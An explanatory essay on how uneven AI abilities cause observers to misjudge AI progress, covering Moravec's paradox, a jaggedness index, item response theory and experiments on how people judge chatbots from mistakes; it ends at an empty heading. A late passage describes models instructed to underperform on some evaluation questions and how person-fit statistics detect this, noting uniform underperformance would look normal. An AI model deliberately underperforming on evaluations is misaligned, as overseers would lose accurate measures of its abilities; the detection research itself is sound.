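# Why observers underestimate AI progress when machine abilities are uneven across tasks

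## What uneven abilities are, and three ways to underestimate progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do some things that few people can do, and fail at things that most people find trivial. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge worked with Claude, Anthropic's language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the hypothesis was the latest of hundreds of long-standing problems solved with AI's help since September. *Prompt Architecture Determines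 Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that early in the same year four leading chatbots, including Claude, told a user who wanted to wash a car to walk to the car wash.

Many observers give the car wash more weight than the theorem, conclude that the system is not intelligent, and discount what it achieves elsewhere. They risk underestimating how far AI has come and how fast it is improving. Observers who consider only the theorem risk overestimating both.

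A task's human difficulty is the share of people who fail it, and its machine difficulty is the share of AI systems, or of attempts by one system, that fail it. Researchers usually measure machine difficulty with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that they can compare systems. The two difficulties don't reliably rise and fall together, so a system that manages tasks people find hard may fail at tasks they find easy. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, described the correlation between them as weak at best. For example, people struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but didn't match people at the cat task until the 2010s.

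A system has uneven, or "jagged", abilities when its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs markedly from the usual human pattern. Nobody is equally good at everything, and even a large group of adults taken together does better on some tasks than on others. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a model as smooth if it has the same peaks and valleys as people, and as jagged only to the extent that it departs from them. Jaggedness depends on the standard used, so people would seem jagged to an observer with the machine's profile.

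Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, turn this into a number. For each task $i$ they take the model's score $x_i$, subtract the human average $\mu_i$, and divide by the human standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which measures how widely people's scores spread:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

They cap each $z_i$ at, for example, 3 in either direction, so that one freakish result cannot swamp the rest. The jaggedness index $J$ is then the standard deviation of the capped values across all $N$ tasks, where $\bar{z}$ is their average:

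$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar{z})^2}$$

A model that scores two standard deviations below people on every task has an index of zero, and so does a model that scores two above on every task, so the index doesn't measure how good a model is.

Their worked example uses two tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 out of 15 on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school pupils, where the human average was 6.24 ($z = 1.99$). On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2% ($z = -1.02$). These scores give an index of 1.50. The index depends a good deal on which people the model is compared with. AIME entrants are a select group, but against ordinary adults, most of whom would score close to zero on that exam, the mathematics $z$ would reach the cap of 3 and the index would be about 2.

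### Moravec's paradox

The mismatch long predates language models. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform like adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox.

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how researchers encountered this unevenness. By 1965 programs were proving theorems in logic and geometry and solving calculus problems. In the early 1970s researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers and were shocked by the results. The reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Two decades later Carnegie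 Mellon had desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a machine that could find and move the pieces was complicated and unreliable.

Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation. Animals have depended on seeing and moving to survive for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have evolved to do both efficiently. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not very good at it in absolute terms. It seems like the highest form of intelligence partly because people had no competition at it before computers.

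He added that nobody appreciates the skill of seeing and moving, because everyone has it. If tasks are scored by how hard people find them, a task that nobody fails scores zero, however much computation it takes. Recognising a cup and adding two and two both score near the bottom, even though recognising a cup occupied engineers for decades.

In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, and the ones AI researchers mostly discuss are not a fair sample. They pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe or telling how bright an image is, because these are uninteresting. They also tend to leave out tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or picking hit songs, because research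 on them makes no progress. Without those two groups, the remaining tasks are all easy for one and hard for the other, so they would fit the paradox even if tasks in general did not. Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation, because reasoning may be built on older faculties rather than being a separate skill. Computer vision, once a favourite example of the paradox, improved abruptly around 2012.

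This criticism seriously weakens Moravec's paradox as a rule for predicting what machines will do next. It does much less to weaken the claim that abilities are uneven, which requires only that human difficulty be a poor guide to machine difficulty over some range of tasks people care about. But Narayanan's point about sampling also applies beyond the paradox, because any estimate of the correlation between human and machine difficulty, including Erdil's "weak at best", depends on which tasks someone chose to count.

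### Where the word "jagged" comes from

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) introduced the image of a jagged frontier to describe an experiment with management consultants. The frontier is the boundary of what AI can do, and it is jagged because tasks that seem about equally hard fall on different sides of it. The study came out as a working paper and, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026.

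The term "jagged intelligence" followed on 25 July 2024, when Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, used it in a social media post. He wanted a word for the strange fact that the best language models could solve complex mathematical problems but still get "very dumb problems" wrong, such as whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Within three minutes Ethan Mollick, one of Dell'Acqua's co-authors, replied with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it before. O'Toole (2026) reproduces the exchange in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

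The consultants' "frontier" is a practical warning about when to trust a tool, while Karpathy's "intelligence" describes the system itself and contrasts it with people. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, quotes a post in which Karpathy wrote that human knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. Mitchell (2026), in *Jagged Intelligence*, likewise writes that a person's skill at one thing often predicts their skill at similar things, but that this is not true of AI.

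### "It can't even do X"

That contrast supplies the material for a very common argument. Somebody calls a chatbot clever, and somebody else answers that it can't even count letters, or compare two decimals, or tell that a car wash requires a car. One social media user, whom IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes, wrote: "Forget the Turing test if an LLM can't pass the car wash test." (An LLM is a large language model. The Turing test asks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation.)

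The reasoning goes as follows. The system fails at X, which almost everybody can do. A person who failed at X would seriously lack ability, so the system must too, and it is not really intelligent. Its successes on hard tasks must then come from something less than intelligence, such as recall of its training text or sheer computing power, so they are weak evidence of how capable it is or how far the field has come.

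The argument is most likely to go wrong when it moves from people to the system, because that step relies on human projection, the assumption that what is easy or hard for people is easy or hard for a machine. Discounting a success because of a silly failure is a separate step, and it is easy to take too far. A wrong answer about a car wash does not make a correct proof incorrect. It can lower one's confidence that the success will carry over to other work, and the doubters may have a point there. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so that a model could settle the deepest conjectures and still struggle to plan a wedding.

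Some sceptics don't use the argument. François Chollet, who designs puzzle benchmarks that ordinary people can solve without training, told Metz that AI "does not have general intelligence", only "a lot of different skills". His view concerns how systems handle unfamiliar tasks, and it rests on many puzzles rather than one embarrassing answer. Someone could hold this view and still expect AI to gain new skills very quickly.

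The X in this argument keeps changing. Metz reports that many of the weaknesses Karpathy and others pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 are gone. People can still make the argument after each weakness is fixed, because somebody can usually find another one to use as X.

### Level, rate and forecast

"Underestimating AI progress" can mean underestimating how capable a system is now (the level), how fast systems are improving (the rate), or what they will do later (the forecast). People can misjudge one of these without misjudging the others. Someone who tried a chatbot carefully last year, for example, may have judged its level accurately but have no idea of the rate.

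An observer underestimates a system's level when they expect it to succeed less often than it does on a stated range of tasks. To show that this has happened, we need to fix a set of tasks in advance, record the observer's predictions, and then compare them with the system's results. The tasks must not be chosen by searching for failures. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,145 trick questions, selected because they tripped up a strong model, and notes that it doesn't measure how often such failures happen in everyday use. Low scores on the benchmark reflect real failures, but they don't show a system's general level.

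Observers also have to say whether they mean a system's floor (results on its weakest tasks), its average over all tasks, or its peak (results on its strongest). On the two tasks in the DeepMind example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's floor was about one standard deviation below the human average, its peak was two above, and its average was half a standard deviation above. A critic could correctly say that it was worse than most people at visual puzzles, but treating that result as its overall level would underestimate its average on the two tasks by one and a half standard deviations.

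Estimating the rate of progress takes at least two measurements on the same tasks at different dates, so a single failure, however absurd, gives no information about it. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, raised the puzzle score from 41% to 75%, from well below the human average to about half a standard deviation above it. The mathematics score rose from 13.20 to 14.25, with little room left for improvement on the exam. Morris and colleagues offer these figures only to illustrate their method, and two tasks are too few to support more than that. But someone who tested each model until it gave a foolish answer would have found one both times, and might reasonably have reported no change despite these gains.

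Showing that forecasters underestimate AI progress requires many dated predictions with known outcomes. An event given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so one surprise proves little. A run of predictions that erred mostly towards "too slow" would be evidence of underestimation, but it would not show that uneven abilities were the cause. Understanding AI reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. But Tao had also said that such a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields, a reason based on the problem itself rather than on chatbots' mistakes. To attribute an error to unevenness, researchers would want to compare people who have seen a system's silly failures with people who have not, and find that the first group expects slower progress and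 is less accurate.

The same unevenness can also lead observers to overestimate AI. In 1965, when programs could already prove theorems, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would within twenty years be able to do any work a man can do. Simon's generation had watched computers do what educated people found difficult and assumed that the easy things would follow. This is also human projection, but from successes instead of failures. Morris and colleagues warn that today's users may make the same mistake, assuming that a model that excels at some tasks must be at least competent at the rest, and trusting it where they shouldn't. AI as Normal Technology argues that current thinking about AI contains both errors. In its account, success at chess and other closed problems leads to alarm that machines will soon out-reason everybody, while the belief that folding laundry will stay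 hard leads to false comfort about robots.

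## Why failing an easy task looks like proof of low ability

People who argue that an AI "can't even do X" assume that its chance of success on any task depends on a single hidden level of ability and the task's difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) call this the ability model in *Human Learning about AI*, and their experiments suggest that people apply it to AI much as they apply it to one another. The model describes people well, which is largely why the argument sounds convincing.

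The ability model has three parts. First, a more able person does at least as well as a less able one on any task. Second, everybody does at least as well on an easier task as on a harder one. Third, success on a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one.

The simplest formula with these properties is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It belongs to item response theory, the statistics that many testing organisations use to score standardised exams:

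$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{ability}-\text{difficulty})}}$$

Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, and the chance of success depends only on the gap between them. The chance is 50% when they are equal, 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, and 95% when it is three units above.

In people, failing an easy task does suggest low ability, for three reasons. Test designers rate a question's difficulty by the share of people who get it wrong, then give it to more people with similar brains and schooling. Human skills also tend to rise and fall together, as Karpathy and Mitchell observed, so a single number captures much of a person's ability. And hard tasks often contain easy ones. Long division involves subtraction, so a pupil who can't subtract will rarely get a long division right.

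Some of the order in test results comes from test designers, who throw out questions that don't fit. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) started with 1,100 questions for a medical exam for language models and kept the 645 that seemed to measure a single ability within each topic. Nobody filters the tasks of everyday life this way, and inferring low ability from failure on an easy task can go wrong even when people judge each other. Dreyfuss and Raux give the example of a non-native speaker who makes grammar mistakes that are basic only to someone who grew up with the language. A native speaker takes them as a sign of poor education.

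### A worked example

Suppose a test-taker's ability is either low (−1) or high (+1), with both equally likely before any test. An easy task has difficulty −2 and a hard task has difficulty +2. The Rasch formula gives the chance of each result at each ability level, and Bayes' rule uses those chances to update the probability that ability is high after a result is observed.

| Result | Chance if ability is high | Chance if ability is low | Probability of high ability afterwards |
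|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the easy task | 4.7% | 26.9% | 15% |
| Passes the easy task | 95.3% | 73.1% | 57% |
| Fails the hard task | 73.1% | 95.3% | 43% |
| Passes the hard task | 26.9% | 4.7% | 85% |

After a test-taker fails the easy task, the probability that they have high ability is 4.7 / (4.7 + 26.9), or 15%. Failing the hard task lowers the probability only to 43%, because most test-takers fail that task whatever their ability. So if the model holds, an observer who has seen only the failure on the easy task has good reason to think the test-taker has low ability.

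Now suppose the same test-taker also passes the hard task. The two results are equally strong evidence in opposite directions, and the probability returns to 50%. It is also 50% for someone who passes the easy task and fails the hard one, where both results are weak evidence. In the Rasch model, only the number of correct answers affects the estimate of ability. The probability of a whole record shows why. Write $\theta$ for ability, $b_j$ for the difficulty of task $j$, and $x_j$ for the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure):

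$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta\sum x_j}\; e^{-\sum x_j b_j}}{\prod_j \left(1+e^{\theta-b_j}\right)}$$

The results give information about the test-taker's ability only through the number of tasks passed. Which tasks those were also affects how likely the record is, but by the same factor at every level of ability.

In the example, that factor is $e^4$, or about 55. The test-taker has a 1.3% chance of failing the easy task and passing the hard one, against a 70% chance of the reverse. The ratio would be the same for a test-taker of any ability, so low ability doesn't explain the odd record. If such records keep turning up, it is more likely that one of the model's assumptions is wrong for this test-taker.

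### Two ways to explain a mixed record

A single odd pair is weak evidence, because a 1.3% event happens about once in 80 tries. But bad luck is a poor explanation when four leading chatbots all give the same wrong answer about a car wash.

Perhaps the difficulty scale isn't the machine's. Suppose that the task people find easy has a difficulty of +2 for the system. Failing it then lowers the probability of high ability only to 43%, and an observer who uses the human figure of −2 and arrives at 15% has underestimated the system. Dreyfuss and Raux also allow for partial versions of this mistake:

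$$\tilde{\delta}^{A} = \lambda\,\delta^{H} + (1-\lambda)\,\delta^{A}$$

Here $\delta^{H}$ is the task's difficulty for humans, $\delta^{A}$ is its difficulty for the machine, and $\tilde{\delta}^{A}$ is the machine difficulty as the observer perceives it. The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0 (no human projection) to 1 (complete projection). An observer with $\lambda = 0.5$ would put the probability of high ability at 27%.

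The system may instead have passed the hard task by memorising or copying the answer. It would then have passed however capable it was, so the success is no evidence about its ability, and the probability stays at 15%.

Sceptics tend to judge difficulty on the human scale and discount the system's success. Believers tend to count the success but stop using the human scale, at least for the task the system failed. If both the failed and the passed task are hard for machines (+2), the probability of high ability is 81%. Two people can therefore apply the same formula correctly to the same two answers and get 15% and 81%.

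Both usually apply their explanation to only half of the record. If human difficulty is a bad guide to what the failure means, it may be a bad guide to what the success means too. Nobody credits a pocket calculator with great intelligence for multiplying ten-digit numbers, for example. If the easy and hard tasks swap places entirely for the machine, the probability returns to 50%, because the success is no longer impressive and the believer can't cite it as evidence of high ability.

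Sceptics have a similar problem when they say that a success was real but narrow. They are then no longer assuming that a single ability underlies every task. That may be reasonable, since Dreyfuss and Raux note that it is still largely an open question whether any one ranking of AI systems holds across tasks. But if skills are separate, a failure at everyday reasoning is also narrow, and an observer can infer little from it about mathematics. A sceptic who calls the proof narrow and the car wash failure revealing needs a reason why the failure should generalise and the success shouldn't. One possible reason is that most work requires some common sense and very little requires proving theorems.

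### What would separate them

The explanations predict different results on new tasks. If a system memorised the answer to a hard question, it should do much worse on a fresh question that needs the same skill. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared results on published questions, paraphrases of them, and newly written equivalents. They checked the method on language models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions. These models scored 18.7 percentage points higher on the original wording than on the paraphrases, after subtracting the same gap for a model without that training. This comparison did not detect models trained on the paraphrases, but testing with the newly written questions did.

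If an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, we wouldn't need to check whether it had memorised the proof, since none existed before. Its ability might still be narrow, which we could test by giving it new, hard problems from other fields.

To test whether the human difficulty scale applies to AI, researchers need human results on many tasks. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) proposes correlating the share of people who answer each question correctly with the probability that a language model assigns to the right answer. A strong correlation would support the sceptic's use of the human scale, and one near zero would undermine it. Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 414 school mathematics questions in August 2023, and it failed roughly a fifth of them at every level of human difficulty. They tested an early system on a single subject, but on those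 questions, failing an easy one should have been no stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one.

The sceptic is assuming what psychometricians (researchers who measure mental abilities and traits) call measurement invariance, which means that a test relates scores to the underlying trait in the same way in both groups, here humans and machines. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems human tests, points out that when invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the trait itself differs between the groups. Either way, an observer cannot simply interpret a machine's score as if it were a human's.

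### How much depends on the formula

The exact return to 50% is a special property of the Rasch model, which treats every task as equally good at separating strong test-takers from weak ones. The two-parameter model drops that assumption. It multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by a number $a$, the task's discrimination:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

The estimate of ability now depends on a count of correct answers weighted by each task's discrimination. The mixed record gives an 11% probability of high ability if the easy task has a discrimination of 2 and the hard task 1, and an 89% probability if those values are swapped. So a sceptic could accept the successes as genuine and still argue that simple questions are better indicators of ability, but would need evidence that they are.

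Tasks do seem to differ in this way for language models. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted these formulas to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight benchmarks, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch assumption on all eight. These benchmarks test safe behaviour, so the results don't establish how much tasks differ in mathematics or reasoning. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) covers knowledge and mathematics questions, and the two-parameter model fitted better than the Rasch model on all 53 slices of its data. That result is weak evidence on its own, because the Rasch model is a special case of the two-parameter model, which could therefore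 hardly have fitted worse than it.

Further versions allow for luck and carelessness. The four-parameter model adds a floor $c$, the chance that someone with very little ability gets the task right anyway, and a ceiling $d$, which falls below 1 if even very able people sometimes slip:

$$P(\text{success}) = c + (d-c)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

In the example, with both discriminations back at 1, a 5% chance of slipping ($d = 0.95$, $c = 0$) raises the probability of high ability after an easy failure from 15% to 24%. It raises the probability after the mixed record to 64%, whereas a 5% floor on the chance of success with no slips ($c = 0.05$, $d = 1$) lowers it to 36%. Whether the mixed record suggests high or low ability therefore depends on whether the observer allows more for accidental failures or for undeserved successes.

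A 5% slip rate is realistic for children. Antoniou, Alkhadim and colleagues (2022), in *A Psychometric Analysis of Raven’s Colored Progressive Matrices*, gave a visual puzzle test to 1,127 Greek children aged 5 to 11 and estimated carelessness at about 4% to 6%, depending on the part of the test. Guessing was more common, at 9% to 23%. For language models, by the more lenient of their two criteria, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that adding a guessing term improved the fit on only one benchmark and adding a slip term improved it on none. But they had estimated difficulty from the language models' own answers. If most models fail a question that people find easy, this method rates the question as hard, so it doesn't treat those failures as slips.

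These changes can greatly alter the estimate of ability, but in all four variations on the example, the combination of an easy failure and a hard success still has a probability below 2%.

### How psychometricians treat odd records in people

Psychometricians have studied such records for decades under the name of person-fit analysis. They estimate a person's ability from the whole test, then ask how probable that person's particular pattern of right and wrong answers would be at that level. One of the most popular measures is the $l_z$ statistic. It takes the logarithm of the pattern's probability, $l$, subtracts the value expected at the estimated ability, and divides by the standard deviation:

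$$l_z = \frac{l - E(l)}{SD(l)}$$

Large negative values of $l_z$ mean the pattern of answers is surprising. With one right answer out of two in the worked example, the best estimate of ability is 0. Passing the easy task and failing the hard one then gives an $l_z$ of +0.5, while the reverse gives −3.8. Two answers are far too few for a real analysis, and even on longer tests the cut-off must be chosen with some care. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) reports that several users had assumed the statistic follows a standard bell curve, until Snijders showed in 2001 that it doesn't when ability is estimated. Meijer and Sijtsma (2001), in *Methodology Review*, add that the chance of catching a misfitting record depends on test length, the person's level and the kind of misfit.

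A low $l_z$ shows that a person's answers don't fit the expected pattern, but not why. In one part of the Greek test, a child known as participant 1107 passed the three easiest puzzles, failed the next three, passed the following five, which were harder, and failed the last. Antoniou and colleagues read this as guessing, because the child's estimated ability was slightly below average, but they note that if the later successes reflect real skill, the same record is an example of carelessness. They couldn't tell which, and suggested that testers might have such a child retake the test or leave the child out when calculating the norms. Sceptics and believers have the same dispute about AI, and the answers alone don't resolve it for a machine or a child.

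Teachers and researchers often resolve this ambiguity anyway, by looking at the total score. *Measuring changes in hydrolysis concept of students taught by inquiry model* describes chemistry pupils who missed easier questions but got a harder one right. It calls some of them lucky guessers and others careless, partly because the pupils it calls careless had very high overall scores. The questions in the careless cases were only 0.13 units apart in difficulty. Under the Rasch formula, a pupil who gets exactly one of two such questions right will get the harder one 47% of the time, so the pattern hardly needs an explanation.

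*A Short Note on Aberrant Responses Bias in Item Response Theory* lists seven causes of aberrant responses proposed by Rob Meijer: sleeping, guessing, cheating, plodding, alignment errors (such as marking answers in the wrong row), extreme creativity, and a lack of some component skill. Only the last is a lack of ability, and it involves only part of that ability. Several of the causes have obvious counterparts in machines. For instance, memorised answers resemble cheating, and a missing component skill is close to what critics mean when they say a chatbot lacks common sense.

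Failing an easy task can lower an ability estimate long afterwards. Rulison and Loken (2009), in *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up*, studied computerised tests that choose each question according to the answers so far. When able students made mistakes early on, the test could underestimate them considerably even after 45 questions. Weak students who began with lucky guesses were overestimated by much less. A scoring formula that allows for lucky guesses but not for slips will tend to produce this pattern, because it discounts a surprising success as possible luck but counts a surprising failure fully as evidence of low ability. Rulison and Loken reduced the underestimation by using the four-parameter model, which allows for slips, and weaker starting assumptions about ability. Observers of AI have the same bias if they are always ready to explain a success as memorisation but never consider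 that a failure might be a slip, or that the task might be harder for machines than for people.

What should a tester do with a misfitting record? *Person Fit Statistics* (2001), a note in *Rasch Measurement Transactions*, repeats four options from earlier work:

- report separate estimates for the parts of the test that do fit the model
- correct the record, for example by removing questions the person never reached, and estimate again
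- withhold the estimate and retest
- accept the estimate because the misfit makes too little difference to matter

The note does not suggest treating the easy failures as the person's true level. It also warns that an improbable record isn't necessarily misleading, and that testers should care more about how much the misfit affects the estimate.

Researchers have started to use the same methods on AI systems. Luo and colleagues gave their medical exam to 71 language models, and most, but not all, did steadily worse as the questions got harder. Codex-mini, one of the strongest, got 88.5% of the easiest questions right and 98.1% of the next easiest. A much weaker model scored 9.6% on easy questions and 13.7% on medium ones. The difficulty ratings were based on the language models' own answers, so these results are unusual even compared with other models. Luo and colleagues suggest that such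 models respond to the surface form of a question, but they don't settle the cause in any individual case. The exam also counted any reply that wasn't in the required one-letter format as wrong, so some of the weaker model's failures may have had nothing to do with medicine.

Machines can also produce misfitting records because someone has told them to change their behaviour during a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed language models to be as cautious as possible on some evaluation questions but not others. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of normal models, person-fit analysis caught at least 80% of these cases. If a model changes its behaviour on every question, its pattern of answers can still look normal, so detecting the change requires comparing its scores with earlier ones.

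## Experiments on how people judge AI from its mistakes

Experiments suggest that people judge how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for humans, and that this leads them to overrate AI on some tasks and underrate it on others. Researchers asked people to predict which questions a system would get right, showed them some of its answers, and then asked them to predict again.

### Predicting what ChatGPT gets right

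Dreyfuss and Raux took their 414 mathematics questions from TIMSS, an international test for school pupils. To measure how hard each question was for people, they gave it to about 40 adults on average. The adults got 67% right and ChatGPT 3.5 got 82%.

Next, 222 people predicted how a randomly chosen person had done on ten of the questions, and 911 others predicted how ChatGPT had done. Participants first tried each question themselves, then estimated the chance, as a percentage, that the person or ChatGPT had got it right. They could earn a few cents for accurate predictions. The researchers never mentioned difficulty, and neither group knew that the other existed.

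For every extra 10 people in 100 who failed a question, participants lowered their predicted chance of a correct answer by 6.5 percentage points for a person and by 3.2 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's actual accuracy hardly changed with how many people failed. Participants overestimated it on the easiest questions, giving it about a 90% chance, and underestimated it on the hardest, giving it 65%, when it got around 80% right on both.

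These errors nearly cancelled out. The average prediction for ChatGPT was 80%, two points below its actual score. Asking participants only for ChatGPT's overall score would have revealed almost no error in their judgement.

Participants may have relied on the human scale more than the raw figures suggest. The slope for ChatGPT is half the slope for people, but participants also thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics than most people. Expecting high ability flattens the slope, because it leads people to expect success even on fairly hard questions. To check this, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the most optimistic tenth of the group that made predictions about people. Their slope was −0.35, very close to the slope for ChatGPT.

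### What one answer changes

The second half of the experiment is more relevant to the "it can't even do X" argument, because that argument starts from a failure. Participants made a prediction for one very hard question. They then saw how ChatGPT (or the person) had answered a different question, either very easy or very hard, and predicted again.

The study's estimates imply that an easy failure lowered the prediction for ChatGPT by about 5 percentage points more than a hard failure did, although the easy failure was no better evidence of low ability. For a person, the extra drop was about 11 points. A hard success raised the prediction for ChatGPT by about 13 points more than an easy success did, and the prediction for a person by about 16. In this experiment, then, applying the human scale to ChatGPT inflated opinions of it after an impressive answer more than it lowered them after a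 silly one.

That imbalance may come partly from the experiment's design. Participants predicted performance only on hard questions, and Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may generalise more between questions of similar difficulty. A success on a hard question was more similar to what participants were predicting than a failure on an easy one. The results might have been different if they had been predicting performance on easy questions.

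Dreyfuss and Raux allow that human projection may not be a bias. Most users know very little about how an AI system works, so it is natural for them to start from how well a person would do. They could avoid the distortion by keeping a separate record for every kind of task, but they would need many more observations before learning anything useful.

### Strange mistakes

Dreyfuss and Raux studied wrong answers that are equally useless but not equally strange, using Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches a user's question to one in a stock of prepared questions and displays an answer that people have already checked. The advice is sound, but sometimes it belongs to a different question. Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on whether to install the seat in the front or the back would be as useless as advice on the best brand of baby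 food, but a person might misunderstand the question in the first way, while few people would make the second mistake.

The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents three good answers from Dewey, followed by two useless ones. About half saw understandable mistakes and the rest saw strange ones. Both groups saw the same questions, but worded differently. Other parents had rated the two sets of mistakes as equally useless. Both groups lowered their estimates of how often Dewey gets things right, but the drop was 80% larger after the strange mistakes.

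At the end, participants chose between a link to Dewey and a link to a collection of parenting articles. Dewey was chosen by 49% of those who had seen understandable mistakes, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used Dewey, or only about 15 and 6 people.

This experiment is the closest of these to the car wash case. Participants had just seen three good answers, yet a strange mistake still put some of them off a mostly reliable chatbot. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the strangeness should hardly matter, because Dewey has its own measure of how similar two texts are, and what seems a wild misreading to a person can be a near miss by that measure. That is plausible for Dewey, but because the experiment compares two groups of parents, it shows only that strangeness affects people's opinions, not how much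 it should.

### From one subject to another

A person who sees a chatbot fail at spelling might doubt its spelling, its grasp of language, or everything it does. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how far people generalise. Participants predicted whether an unnamed language model would get a question right, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise their prediction. The 18,972 judgements covered questions from 79 benchmark tasks, in subjects ranging from law and literature to arithmetic and logic puzzles.

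In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most pairs didn't change anyone's prediction, so the researchers had to train a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would. Most pairs failed mainly, it seems, because people saw no connection between the two questions. A right answer about a television sitcom didn't affect what they expected in arithmetic, but a wrong answer in chemistry made them doubt the model on metabolism. Dreyfuss and Raux interpret this to mean that people apply the ability model within groups of related subjects, linking mathematics to physics but not to literature. If so, a silly failure often hurts a system's reputation less than the "it can't even do X" argument implies.

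Wrong answers still had more influence than right ones. BERT estimated a 46% chance that people would change their prediction after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. Both figures are probably too high for random pairs, because BERT was trained mostly on pairs chosen as likely to change people's predictions, but the survey itself showed a similar gap. Difficulty also mattered, at least in the examples the researchers looked at. When a model got a basic question about colour right, people's expectations of it on a complex chemistry question barely rose, but they fell when it got the colour question wrong.

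*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* found something that is hard to square with this.

In a 2023 study, participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. They also tended to overestimate the AI's abilities relative to their own. Perhaps people form a general impression of a system that one answer isn't enough to change.

Vafa and colleagues also argue that a stronger model can serve people worse. In their imaginary example, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but fails at the simpler single-variable kind. A user who tries the weaker model soon learns to use it only for arithmetic, where it is never wrong. A user who sees the stronger model succeed at multivariable calculus may assume it can do all mathematics.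 If the user then asks about the three topics equally often, the stronger model will be wrong a third of the time.

To look for this in real models, the researchers scored how well people's beliefs would match the results of eight language models:

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b) = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, $b$ is the person's belief that it will answer correctly, and $\alpha$ is the weight on wrong answers. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 suits a user who will rely on a model whenever its chance of success is above 50%, and setting it to 99 suits one who requires 99%. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. With $\alpha$ at 1, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored lowest, at 0.466. With $\alpha$ at 99, Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392, and GPT-4 lowest, at 0.379.

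Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence where mistakes do serious harm. Their results are decent evidence that people are no better at spotting where a strong model will fail than where a weak one will, but they don't show that people would suffer more harm from mistakes by using the strong one. When $\alpha$ is 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and the figures imply that people would give both models a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The rescaling also removes any advantage GPT-4 would get from making fewer mistakes. The beliefs were BERT's estimates, not answers from participants.

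### From one system to another

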